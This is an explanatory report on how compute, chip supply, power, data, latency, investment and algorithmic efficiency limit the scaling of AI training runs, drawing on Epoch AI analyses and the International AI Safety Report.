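# How hardware and algorithmic limits on AI scaling enter safety evaluation and governance

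## Compute, chips and algorithmic efficiency: the terms and the arithmetic

Developers train AI models by running enormous numbers of simple arithmetic operations on specialised chips, and using the finished models requires the same kind of chips. Researchers call this computing power compute and measure it in operations, chip-hours or money. Compute is scarce. A few firms make the chips, the chips draw electricity on the scale of large cities, and training one leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars. But researchers keep finding methods that reach the same performance with less compute. Forecasters of AI progress, testers who look for dangerous abilities and lawmakers who regulate AI have to account for both the scarcity of compute and these gains in efficiency, and much of their work relies on a few simple calculations.

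### Counting the operations

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, with fixed rules for combining them. It processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. During training, the model takes in a stretch of text and predicts each next token (the forward pass). The training program then measures the error, works backwards to find how much each parameter contributed to it, and adjusts them all slightly (the backward pass). Developers repeat this over trillions of tokens in a stage called pre-training. In post-training, they adjust the parameters further using selected examples, human ratings or problems with checkable answers. Running the finished model is called inference and requires only forward passes.

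Every pass costs operations. The unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as a single addition or multiplication. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced the model GPT-3, gives the count in an appendix. On the forward pass each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition for every token, which makes 2 FLOP. The backward pass has two sets of derivatives to compute, each about as expensive as the forward pass, which makes 4 more. Hence the rule:

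training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) gave the same factor of 6 a few months earlier, and *Truncate or Not?* (2026) still treats it as the usual convention. The factor is an approximation that leaves out attention, the step that relates the tokens of a text to one another. The GPT-3 paper put attention at under 10% of total compute for the models of its day, but the share rises with longer texts.

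Meta's largest Llama 3 model is a good worked example because Meta published nearly all the information needed for the calculation. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the model has 405 billion parameters and was pre-trained on 15.6 trillion tokens. Six times 405 billion times 15.6 trillion is about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is also the figure Meta reports.

Many recent models are "mixtures of experts", which send each token through only a fraction of their parameters, and for these the rule counts only the active ones. *UberWeb* (2026) lists a model called Trinity Large with 400 billion parameters, of which 13 billion are active for any one token. By the rule, training it on 17 trillion tokens takes about 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Using the full 400 billion would give an answer about thirty times too high.

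Because parameters and tokens are design choices, a developer can use the rule to estimate total training compute before the run begins. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, count this among the main reasons to use training compute as a first filter in law. They recommend counting only pre-training compute, because post-training usually added only about 1%, and the highest figure they knew of for a general-purpose model was 14%. But Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, found that capability improvements increasingly come from post-training and from extra compute at the time of use, so the pre-training total is a weaker guide to what a model can do than it was in 2024.

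### From operations to days and dollars

FLOP counts the total operations in a computation, while FLOP per second measures how fast a chip performs them. The two are easy to confuse, and some rules use one and some the other. Heim and Koessler give the example of an Nvidia A100, an older AI chip with a top speed of 3.12 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. Running at that speed for a week, it would perform 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP.

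No real training run keeps its chips at top speed, because they spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other. Engineers call the share of the top speed that a run achieves its utilisation. With that, the length of a run is

time = training compute ÷ (number of chips × top speed per chip × utilisation)

A cluster of 16,000 chips, each with a top speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second and a utilisation of 40%, performs 6.4 × 10¹⁸ useful operations per second. At that rate, the Llama total would take 5.9 million seconds, or a little over 68 days. These round numbers are close to Meta's actual set-up, which used up to 16,000 Nvidia H100 chips at a utilisation of 38 to 43%.

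A decrease in one of the three terms in the denominator can be offset by an increase in another. With half as many chips, the run takes about 137 days, and doubling the speed of those chips brings it back to 68. A developer who can get neither more chips nor faster ones can only wait longer or train a smaller model. *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023) cites a training time of about 21 days on 2,048 A100s for the 65-billion-parameter model in the first Llama generation. The 405-billion-parameter model would have needed about four years on that cluster.

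Adding chips speeds up training slightly less than proportionally. Meta's utilisation fell from 43% on 8,192 chips to 41% on 16,384. Larger clusters also break down more often. Because the chips work in lockstep, one faulty chip can force the whole job to restart. Over 54 days, Meta counted 466 interruptions, of which 419 were unplanned, and hardware caused most of those. Meta still spent more than 90% of that time on useful training, which required a good deal of automation.

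The same formula can be used to estimate the cost of a run. The 68-day run uses about 26 million chip-hours. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, Denain and Wu (2026) assume $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour for comparable chips. At those rates, the run would cost roughly $40 million to $80 million to rent. A frontier run trains a model at or near the highest general capability of its time. Bengio and colleagues put the computing cost of a current one at about $500 million.

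### Where the chips come from

A few companies hold nearly the whole market at most of the stages between a chip design and a running data centre. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's designs make up most of the world's AI compute. Google, AMD and Amazon are the other large American designers. The Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates the logic wafers, the silicon that does the calculating, and Epoch AI estimates that it has about 90% of the world's advanced fabrication. High-bandwidth memory, which holds the parameters and feeds them to the logic fast enough to keep it busy, comes from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. TSMC then joins logic and memory in a step called advanced packaging. Fabrication happens about 16 weeks before a chip ships and packaging about 8 weeks before, so an extra chip takes about four months even when every stage has spare capacity.

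A shortage at any one stage of chip production holds up the rest, and the bottleneck shifts over time. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) identifies packaging as the bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025, followed by memory, which Epoch AI expects to remain the bottleneck through 2027. Memory had grown to about two-thirds of the component cost of an AI chip by the end of 2025. Logic was less of a constraint, since the four big chip designers took only about 11% of advanced wafers and could outbid makers of phones and PCs for more. They had no such room to expand in packaging and memory, because they were already buying over 90% of the world's supply of each in 2025.

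Finished chips go into data centres, where ownership is also concentrated. According to Epoch AI, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent from companies like these, which exposes them to changes in rental prices. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reported that the price of a chip-hour rose about 30% during the first months of 2026.

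Each of Meta's H100s was rated at 700 watts, so 16,000 of them need about 11 megawatts, excluding cooling and networking. The world's AI chips need over 10 gigawatts, roughly twice the consumption of New York City, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. Whether power, chips and money can keep pace with demand up to 2030 is a separate forecasting problem. Industry concentration matters more directly for governance, because a government that wants to restrict or monitor AI chips has only a few companies to deal with.

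### Better algorithms as extra chips

Researchers keep improving training methods, which everything so far has treated as fixed. Algorithmic efficiency is how little compute a method needs to reach a given level of performance, and it improves with better architectures, data and training recipes. Bengio and colleagues give the example of GPT-5, which OpenAI probably trained with less compute than its predecessor GPT-4.5, but which scored higher on a range of tests.

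Analysts combine hardware and methods in one measure, effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a reference date. Suppose the best method of 2024 needed 10²⁵ FLOP to reach a certain test score and a newer method needs 2.5 × 10²⁴, a fourfold gain. A developer who uses 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP with the newer method has an effective compute of 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the number of actual operations someone using the 2024 method would need to match the result. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) write in *From AGI to ASI* that better algorithms have the same net effect as a larger fleet of chips.

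Heim and Koessler consider effective compute a better proxy for risk than raw training compute, but much harder to measure. To count physical operations, an auditor needs the number of parameters and training tokens. To calculate effective compute, the auditor also needs a reference method, a test for comparing the new method with it, and an estimate of how the reference method would have performed at a scale where probably nobody ever ran it. A limit written in raw FLOP is therefore easy to check, but it permits more capable models each year as methods improve.

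### One copy, many copies

Training the 405-billion-parameter model took thousands of chips, but running a copy takes only sixteen. At two bytes per parameter, the model fills 810 gigabytes. A standard machine with eight H100s has 640 gigabytes of memory, so Meta spread each copy over two machines. At the utilisation assumed above, training the model on sixteen chips would have taken about 188 years.

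Running a single copy takes little compute, but every token adds to the total. Inference takes about 2 FLOP per parameter per token and training takes about 6, so inference compute matches training compute once the model has processed three times as many tokens in use as it did in training. For Llama that is about 47 trillion tokens. A popular service can process that many, and models that write out long chains of reasoning before they answer reach that number faster. Measured in chip-hours, inference matches training after fewer tokens, because it tends to achieve lower utilisation.

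This is why a developer's fleet is much larger than any one training run requires. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, more than a hundred times the size of Meta's Llama cluster. It also estimates that OpenAI split its compute that year about evenly between research and development and serving customers. Epoch AI infers that Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on research and development compute and $2.7 billion on inference in 2025.

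Final training runs, which produce the named models, take a small share of spending on research and development compute. Denain and Wu found that they took 9.6% of this spending at OpenAI in 2024, and 22.6% and 12.3% at the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai over roughly the following year. The rest went to small-scale experiments, generating training data, and training models that were never released. Experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so they probably account for a somewhat smaller share of operations than of spending. Three companies is a small sample, and the estimate for each has wide error bars, but the companies differ so much in size and business that the common pattern is hard to dismiss.

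Safety research and pre-release testing draw on the same fleet of chips, so safety teams compete with product and other research teams for chip time, especially when chips are short. It is hard for outsiders to tell how much compute safety work gets, because Denain and Wu do not separate it from other research and developers rarely disclose how they allocate their compute.

### What the limits decide

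A developer's most obvious decision is what to train. With 100,000 of the chips in the example above, it can perform about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days. To get a better model than that much compute would normally produce, it needs a better method.

Compute also limits what testers can run. Renting sixteen chips costs $24 to $48 an hour at Denain and Wu's prices, which is trivial for a short quiz but adds up over hundreds of long tasks with several attempts at each. Testers therefore set a token budget, a cap on the text a model may process and produce on a task. Models can do substantially better on hard mathematics and science questions when they have more compute to work through them, so a low score under a small budget may reflect the budget. A test of one version of a model is also imperfect evidence about a version that is cheaper to run. When Meta's engineers stored some of Llama's numbers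 at lower precision to speed it up, its benchmark scores stayed strong, but it occasionally produced corrupted answers until they corrected the method.

In deployment, the number of copies of a model that can run at once matters. Epoch AI calculates that the chips in place at the end of 2025 could produce between 500 million and 20 billion tokens a second from a large open model, depending mostly on how much text each request contains. In Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, Jason Li estimates that memory shipped through 2027 could run 33 million to 171 million agents at once on frontier models, or billions on efficient open ones. These ranges are wide largely because the memory and arithmetic needed per copy vary, and better algorithms change both.

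## Whether training runs can keep growing to 2030: Epoch AI's study of four constraints

By 2024, the compute used in the largest training runs had been growing about fourfold a year, faster than mobile phone use or solar capacity grew at their peaks. That August, Epoch AI published *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, which examined whether any technical limit would stop this growth before the end of the decade. The largest runs at the time used about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Six more years of fourfold annual growth would bring that to about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, and Epoch AI concluded that a run of this size would probably be feasible. It would use about 10,000 times as much compute as GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, which itself used roughly 10,000 times as much as GPT-2.

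Epoch AI looked at four possible limits: electricity, chip manufacturing, training data and latency, which is the unavoidable delay between one step of a calculation and the next. It estimated the largest training run that each would allow in 2030.

| Constraint | Largest run in 2030 (FLOP) | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Power | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ | Electricity supply for US data centres grows no faster than utilities and analysts forecast |
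| Chips | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ | Production of AI chips grows 30% to 100% a year |
| Data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² | Images and video can supplement text |
| Latency | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² | Networks keep their present design, and developers can process somewhat more text at once as models grow |

The headline figure is a central estimate, and the low-end estimates for power, chips and data are all below it. If power is at the low end of its range, the largest possible run would be ten times smaller, and training compute growing fourfold a year would reach that limit about 20 months earlier.

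### Power

The power estimate starts from Meta's largest Llama 3 run. Its 16,000 chips needed about 1,700 watts each, including networking, other processors and cooling, or 27 megawatts in all. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP is 5,000 times larger. Epoch AI expected three changes to reduce the power it needs: chips would become 4 times more energy-efficient, switching from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers would double efficiency again, and runs would last 3 times as long, spreading the same work over more days. Together these cut the requirement by a factor of 24, to about 200 times the power of Meta's run, or 6 gigawatts.

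On the supply side, Epoch AI put the power capacity of US data centres at about 40 gigawatts and projected up to 90 by 2030, of which uses other than AI would take 60. The largest AI company might hold a third of the remaining 30 and devote 80% of its share to one run, or 8 gigawatts. Allowing for uncertainty in each step, the range is 2 to 45 gigawatts. A single campus could probably supply only 1 to 5, so the higher figures would require a developer to split one run across distant data centres, as Google reportedly did for Gemini Ultra.

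Generating the electricity is easier than delivering it. Epoch AI calculated that even if AI developers paid for all the new power plants themselves, power would add only about 40% to the cost of the chips in 2030, and a gas or solar plant takes under two years to build. But transmission lines take about ten years, the average wait to connect a new plant to the grid is five years, and transformers can take two years to arrive. Epoch AI therefore thought power was the constraint most likely to bind first, but also that, with three to five years' notice, it would be easier to expand than chip production.

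The assumption that runs will get longer is probably the weakest part of this calculation. A developer that trains for many months risks losing its lead to a rival that starts later with better chips and methods. In a later study with EPRI, a research institute for the electricity industry, Epoch AI expected run lengths to grow by only 10% to 20% a year and forecast that the largest runs would draw 4 to 16 gigawatts in 2030. If runs don't get longer, the 2024 calculation gives about 17 gigawatts instead of 6. Epoch AI did not model in detail whether the grid could meet the demand forecast in the EPRI study, and warned that the upper end might not be feasible.

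### Chips and data

Packaging and memory, rather than logic wafers, limited the production of AI chips in 2024. Epoch AI assumed that production would grow 30% to 100% a year and that each new chip would be faster. It then subtracted the chips that other developers would buy and those that would be used to serve customers. This left the equivalent of 100 million H100s for one run in the central case, with a range of 20 million to 400 million. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP needs almost 20 million.

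This part of the forecast has held up well so far. The study assumed that chip speed would rise 44% a year, so its range for production implies that the computing capacity of new chips would grow 1.9 to 2.9 times a year. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated in November, puts the actual figure at 2.5 times a year since 2024. The study also focused on the right components, since packaging and memory have stayed scarcer than logic. *3 Bottlenecks to AI Compute*, a summary of the chip analyst Dylan Patel's views, reports his forecast that a coming memory shortage will be more serious than any problem with logic or power. Chip shipments have kept rising despite these shortages. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Broadcom's shipments of TPUs, the AI chips that Google designs, doubled in computing capacity between the second and third quarters of 2026, to the equivalent of 2 million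 H100s.

The data constraint follows from a rule of thumb called Chinchilla scaling, which says that a developer gets the most from its compute by training on about 20 tokens per parameter. Epoch AI estimated that the indexed web holds about 500 trillion tokens of distinct text, which would suit a model with 25 trillion parameters. Training compute is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens, so this run would use 7.5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, less than half of the forecast 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. A run of the forecast size would need about 800 trillion tokens.

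Epoch AI made up the difference with images and video, counting each image and each second of video as 22 tokens, which adds roughly 400 trillion tokens. The range for data is so wide because this conversion rate is little more than a guess (Epoch AI considers anything from 2 to 290 tokens plausible) and nobody knows how much a model's reasoning would gain from so much video.

Developers have since found another way around the data shortage. They can have models attempt problems whose answers a program can check, then train on the successful attempts. The 2024 study left such synthetic data out of its estimates, but suggested that relying on it would roughly double the compute needed for a model. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a 2025 report for Google DeepMind, gives the example of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1, whose developers reportedly turned tens of millions of human-written tokens into trillions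 of generated ones. According to the report, developers could exhaust public text before 2027 without having to stop scaling. The method works best in mathematics and programming. Bengio and colleagues warn that where answers are hard to check, as in strategic planning, errors can compound from one generation of models to the next.

### Why latency is different

Given time, money can relieve a shortage of power, chips or data, but it does much less for latency, because some of the work in a training run has to happen in order. The model's parameters must be adjusted after each batch of text before the next batch can start. Within a batch, each layer of the model needs the output of the layer before it. Extra chips can share the work inside a layer, but they cannot start on a layer before its input is ready.

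Each layer also takes a minimum time to process a batch, however little work each chip has to do. On the hardware that Epoch AI examined, starting a calculation on a chip takes about 4.5 microseconds, and sharing the result among the eight chips of a server takes about 9.2 microseconds. A layer requires eight such rounds per batch across the forward and backward passes, so it takes at least 110 microseconds.

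Epoch AI calculated that the largest model that could be trained within nine months would have 700 trillion parameters, assuming batches of 60 million tokens and a slightly more cautious 120 microseconds per layer. By the Chinchilla rule, it would train on 14 quadrillion tokens, or about 230 million batches in a row. That leaves a tenth of a second per batch, enough for about 850 layers. A bigger model would have more layers and need more batches, so it would miss the nine-month deadline no matter how many chips the developer bought. The limit is 6 × 10³¹ FLOP, but it falls to about 7 × 10³⁰ in a more realistic cluster, where chips in different servers also have to exchange results and each layer takes about 400 microseconds.

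Bigger batches would mean fewer of them, but beyond a threshold called the critical batch size, extra text in a batch barely improves the update that follows. Splitting a run across the country adds another delay. Signals in optical fibre travel at two-thirds of the speed of light, and each update on an 11,000-kilometre loop between data centres would take at least 110 milliseconds.

Engineers could raise the latency limit with more direct connections between chips, larger servers, or models with fewer layers. Developers can fund that research, but its success is less certain than the gain from using more chips to do more of the parallel work. This is mostly theoretical for this decade, because even the lowest estimate of the latency limit is 15 times the size of the 2030 run.

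### The largest runs since 2024

The largest training run in Epoch AI's public records as of September 2026 was for Grok 4, from xAI (now SpaceXAI), and used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Grok 4 came out in July 2025, when growth of 4 times a year would have given only about 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. From Grok 4's release, growth of 3 times a year would be enough to reach 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2030.

More than a year without a larger known run is weak evidence that growth has slowed. Developers disclose little about their closed models, and Epoch AI sometimes has to infer a model's training compute from its benchmark scores. A pause could also have causes other than physical limits. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that the big developers were putting much of their compute into experiments to find better training recipes before committing to long runs. Grok 4 had more pre-training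 data than any earlier model, yet testers did not find it markedly better than smaller rivals such as GPT-5.

Data centres have kept growing, though unevenly. Epoch AI found that the capacity of the largest AI data centre had doubled every seven months since August 2024. The largest now, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the capacity of 1.5 million H100s, so the 2030 run would need about thirteen sites that size. In posts that appear in Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, Epoch AI predicts no meaningfully larger site before the second half of 2027, and then a return to the trend. Meta's Hyperion site should reach the capacity of 3.7 million H100s in January 2028.

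Access to the grid still shapes where AI companies build. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes how Anthropic assembled 1.43 gigawatts of capacity from five sites with several site developers. These developers supplied large power connections, completed grid studies, permits and equipment, all of which were scarcer than land. Using several developers let Anthropic build in parallel instead of waiting for one company to prepare every site.

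### What investors will pay for

The 2024 study assessed physical feasibility. Epoch AI noted that the cluster for a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would cost hundreds of billions of dollars, but left open whether anyone would pay for it. In *AI in 2030*, Epoch AI projected a smaller run of 10²⁹ FLOP, which would draw about 10 gigawatts and use a cluster worth about $200 billion, and called investment the largest uncertainty. The cost may be higher still, since The Information cites an estimate by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that a gigawatt of capacity can cost as much as $50 billion. At that price, the 6 gigawatts in the original forecast would cost $300 billion, and the 16 gigawatts at the top of the EPRI range would cost $800 billion.

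In another analysis, Epoch AI argues that growth will slow even if investors stay willing, because larger projects take longer. A developer can rent a few thousand chips almost at once, but buying tens of thousands takes about half a year. A new data centre takes one to two years, a very large one up to three, and a new chip factory four to five. Investors do not want to risk a thousandfold expansion in one step, so they pay for perhaps a tenfold one, wait to see what the resulting models earn, and then decide on the next. Epoch AI's best guess is that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to this wait. The dollar value of OpenAI's compute stock was growing 2.2 times a year, which would bring it to a trillion dollars around 2030. With the longer waits, it would reach that value around 2035.

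The argument applies to a company's whole stock of compute, so its largest training run could keep growing fivefold a year for another year or two if the company gave training a bigger share of that stock. Epoch AI also concedes that determined builders can be much faster than the norm. xAI, for example, finished its first Colossus data centre in 122 days.

Evidence from 2026 supports the claim about construction better than the claim about investors. *Trends in AI* gives the build time of a gigawatt-scale data centre as 2.1 years, about what the lead-time analysis assumed. But investors have not waited for proof of returns. Epoch AI traced nearly $50 billion of debt financing an Anthropic building programme announced when the company's annualised revenue was below $9 billion. Most of the money came from institutions that lent against Anthropic's promise to lease the equipment and buildings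 for years.

The lenders did want protection. Broadcom, which profits from the sale of the chips, agreed to cover losses on $30 billion of the debt, and Google gave similar support for the data centres. Lenders charged 5.75% on the largest protected portion and 8.5% on the $4.5 billion without Broadcom's backing, which also ranked behind the rest for repayment. Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit, but The Information calls capital the primary bottleneck. The Anthropic deals are good evidence that companies can finance one or two gigawatts ahead of revenue, but much weaker evidence that they can finance a cluster several times that size, because the guarantors would have to take on several times the risk.

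### Customers need the same chips

The 2024 study assumed that a developer could start a training run with 80% of its compute, but Epoch AI's study with EPRI describes AI power demand as split about equally between training, experiments and inference. If the largest developer could spare only a third of its capacity for the run, the same 30 gigawatts of American supply would provide 3.3 gigawatts, about half of what the forecast requires, instead of 8. A developer could pause experiments to make room, but it could hardly stop serving paying customers.

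In *AI in 2030*, Epoch AI argues that customer demand should not crowd out training over the long run, because a better-trained model needs less compute to give an equally good answer. On the evidence so far, a tenfold increase in training compute can replace roughly a tenfold increase in inference compute. A developer that uses 1 unit of compute for training and 100 for inference could therefore deliver the same quality with 10 units for each, reducing the total from 101 to 20. Heavy use is thus a reason to train more, and developers should end up allocating similar amounts of compute to training and inference.

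That argument assumes that a developer can plan its fleet as a whole, but it has to order capacity before it knows how many customers it will have. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that Anthropic's servers were not keeping up with demand and that paying customers were running into usage limits and outages. When capacity is this short, every chip a developer reserves for training reduces the revenue it needs to pay for the next cluster. Hardware better suited to running AI agents provides some relief. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6 times.

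The leading developers have so far avoided much of this conflict by taking a growing share of the world's chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15% to 20% of all working AI compute at the end of 2025. If their compute quadruples every year while the world's total triples, their share will double in about two and a half years and reach about 80% within five. After that, they can grow only as fast as the industry. For their compute to keep quadrupling, the industry would have to more than double its spending every year from a base of perhaps $1 trillion. Epoch AI considers this feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth.

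A forum comment, *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws*, predicts an earlier slowdown. Its author expects training systems of 2 gigawatts in 2028, compared with 5 gigawatts if the trend since 2022 continued. Once a company has 10 gigawatts, half of it for inference, the author expects its training runs to grow little faster than chip price-performance improves. This is one person's forecast, but it rests on the same consideration as Epoch AI's, that the fast growth of recent years came largely from buying more chips, and chip purchases cannot grow faster than budgets for long.

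### The projection in the International AI Safety Report

The *International AI Safety Report* of 2026, which governments use as a common account of the evidence on AI risk, builds on this work. Bengio and colleagues estimate that training compute grows about 5 times a year and that the largest models of 2030 could use roughly 3,000 times more compute than today's. They accept Epoch AI's finding that chips and energy will probably not prevent this, but say that uncertainty about continued investment is a major reason why AI's future capabilities are hard to predict. One of their examples is GPT-4.5, which improved about as much as expected from its extra compute. OpenAI still discontinued it, which illustrates that a larger model can work as planned and not be worth its cost.

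Bengio and colleagues use the projection to show that rapid progress could continue, but they do not derive a probability of harm from it. They set it beside four scenarios from the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, in which progress by 2030 stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. Progress could stall if investment falls or access to compute is limited, while the scenario in which it continues assumes no substantial limits on compute or data before 2030. The OECD considers all four scenarios plausible, and Bengio and colleagues conclude that governments need contingency plans for several of them.

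How large a run 3,000-fold growth would produce depends heavily on the starting point. Growth from 10²⁶ FLOP would lead to a run of 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP, close to what Epoch AI thought in 2024 would be feasible. Starting from Grok 4 would lead to 1.5 × 10³⁰ FLOP, which is possible only near the top of Epoch AI's range for power.

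## How fast better algorithms reduce the compute a model needs

Projections of training compute count raw operations, but developers in 2030 will also have better methods than today's. To measure the effect of better methods, researchers fix a level of performance and track how much training compute a model needs to reach it. Published estimates of how fast this requirement falls range from about 3-fold to about 60-fold a year.

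### The early estimates

Image recognition was the first field in which researchers measured how fast better algorithms reduce the compute a model needs. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) estimated that the compute needed for a given accuracy halved about every nine months, with a 95% confidence interval from under 4 months to over 25. An earlier study had estimated a halving time of 16 months.

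Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, applied the idea to 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, measuring performance by how well a model predicts text. Later models usually have more parameters and training data as well as better methods, so a simple comparison of old and new models would not separate these effects. They therefore fitted a statistical model in which performance depends on the number of parameters, the number of training tokens and the date. In this statistical model, parameters and tokens each become more effective every year. Because training compute depends on the product of the two, the growth rates of their effectiveness add up to one rate for compute. The compute needed to reach a given performance halved about every eight months, which is a reduction of a little under threefold a year and roughly 22,000-fold over the whole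 period.

This approach assumes, falsely, that all developers have equally good methods at any given date. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Anson Ho, the 2024 study's lead author, concedes that the assumption could bias the result in either direction, and that progress could be up to nine times slower than estimated.

### What the gains came from

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, ran experiments to look for the causes of the 22,000-fold gain. They trained small transformers, the design behind nearly all current language models, and replaced one component at a time with an older equivalent. The components included the activation function, the method of tracking word order, the normalisation that keeps the model's internal numbers in a stable range, and the optimiser that adjusts the parameters. After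 each swap, they measured how much more compute the model needed to predict text equally well.

Most of these components saved less than half the compute, and the learning-rate schedule made almost no difference. The improvements also overlapped. The individual gains, including the one from replacing the older LSTM design with transformers, multiply to 21.7-fold, but all the changes together produced only a 7.9-fold improvement. Adding estimates from other research for mixtures of experts, better data and better ways of splitting text into tokens raised the total to about 76-fold, which left a gap of about 290-fold.

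Gundlach and colleagues then tested whether the size of a gain depends on the amount of compute. They compared an LSTM, which reads a text in order and carries forward a running summary, with a transformer, which can relate any token directly to any other. Both predict text better with more compute, but the transformer improves faster. It needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach an easy target for prediction error, and 29 times less to reach a harder one. A transformer with 2017-style components improved with compute at almost the same rate as a modern one, which suggests that the smaller inventions since then give about the same gain at any scale.

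They extrapolated these trends to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023:

| Change | Estimated gain at 2023 budgets |
|---|---|
| From LSTMs to early transformers | 352-fold |
| From the 2020 scaling rule, which favoured more parameters, to the Chinchilla rule, which favours more data | 3.7-fold |
| All the changes whose value does not depend on scale | 2.6-fold |
| Total | about 3,360-fold |

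The first two changes account for 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale, which suits gains that multiply. The total is equivalent to about 2.1-fold a year and is 6.5 times smaller than the 2024 estimate. Better data, better tokenisation, many small inventions or an error in the extrapolation could explain the difference.

Reviewing an earlier version of the paper, Epoch AI noted that the LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the result for 2023 depends on extrapolating the trend more than 100,000-fold. That version also gave a total gain of 6,930-fold, about twice the current figure. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers and very little time on LSTMs, so a better-tuned LSTM might close some of the gap. The experiments are good evidence that gains from a new architecture can grow with scale, but much weaker evidence for any particular total.

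If gains do grow with scale, there is no single rate of algorithmic progress. Suppose a developer trains a mixture-of-experts transformer every year, using more compute each time but no new ideas. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the model's efficiency relative to an LSTM would grow about 63% a year, because the transformer's advantage widens with compute, while its efficiency relative to an ordinary transformer would stay constant at twofold. Any figure for effective compute therefore depends on which older method the analyst uses as the reference.

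### From text prediction to benchmark scores

People use language models to solve problems, and text prediction is only an indirect measure of that. Benchmarks are more direct, but most are useful for only a year or two, because early models fail nearly every question and later ones answer nearly all of them. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got around this by combining 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, into one scale. They assumed that

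score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty))

where σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%, and the slope determines how quickly scores change on either side of that point. A computer then finds the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce the known scores. Two models that never took the same test become comparable through other models that took both tests.

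To separate better methods from more compute, they used a second equation:

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k is the benefit of extra compute and b is the quality of the methods. The estimate of k, which averaged 0.168, comes from three generations of Meta's Llama models, because models within a generation share a training recipe but differ in size. Among the most capable models at each date, b rose by 0.297 a year. Dividing 0.297 by 0.168 gives 1.77, the amount by which the natural logarithm of compute can fall each year without loss of capability. Since e to the power 1.77 is about 6, the compute needed fell about sixfold a year.

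The weak point is k, which is estimated from only twelve models. The Llama 2 models imply a fourfold annual gain and the Llama 3.1 models about a twentyfold one. Allowing for statistical error, the range is from no gain to fiftyfold. The method also assumes that better algorithms help equally at every scale, contrary to what Gundlach and colleagues found. Ho, Denain and colleagues acknowledge this problem but had too few models to test for it.

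### Why the estimates run from 3 to 60

The highest estimate comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Scher, 2025), an analysis for MIRI, a research group concerned with the risks of advanced AI. For each of a series of scores on an index that averages ten benchmarks, Scher tracked the least compute any model had used to reach that score, and fitted a line to the successive records between 2023 and 2025. The compute needed fell nearly 60-fold a year on a weighted average across the scores, and 16-fold at the median.

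The average is much higher than the median partly because of one score level where the requirement appeared to fall 30,000-fold a year. Grok 3 reached that level first, using an enormous amount of compute. Claude 3.7 Sonnet matched it about a week later with far less, according to the available estimates. Better algorithms can't have appeared in a week, so part of the fall reflects how inefficient Grok 3 was. But when Scher left Grok 3 out, the requirement at that level still fell more than 3,000-fold a year, so Grok 3 doesn't explain most of the fall. When a commenter objected to the influence of Grok 3 and the largest Llama 3.1 model, Scher removed both. The average fell to 44-fold and the median stayed at 16-fold, which makes the median more trustworthy. His own estimate, which takes other research into account, is 20-fold a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

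The choice of models explains much of the remaining disagreement. Scher measured catch-up, which is how quickly anyone can match an existing capability. Later developers know that the goal is achievable, often know roughly how the first developer reached it, and can train on the first model's outputs. Ho, Denain and colleagues studied the most capable models at each date and excluded those they knew to be distilled (trained on a stronger model's outputs).

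Distillation can look like a huge gain because analysts usually count only the compute for the smaller model. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the capabilities of the BERT language model at 3% of its training compute, but making DistilBERT required training BERT first. Whether to count such a gain depends on which developer is using it. It helps a company that can obtain a stronger model's outputs, but not a developer trying to build the first model of its kind.

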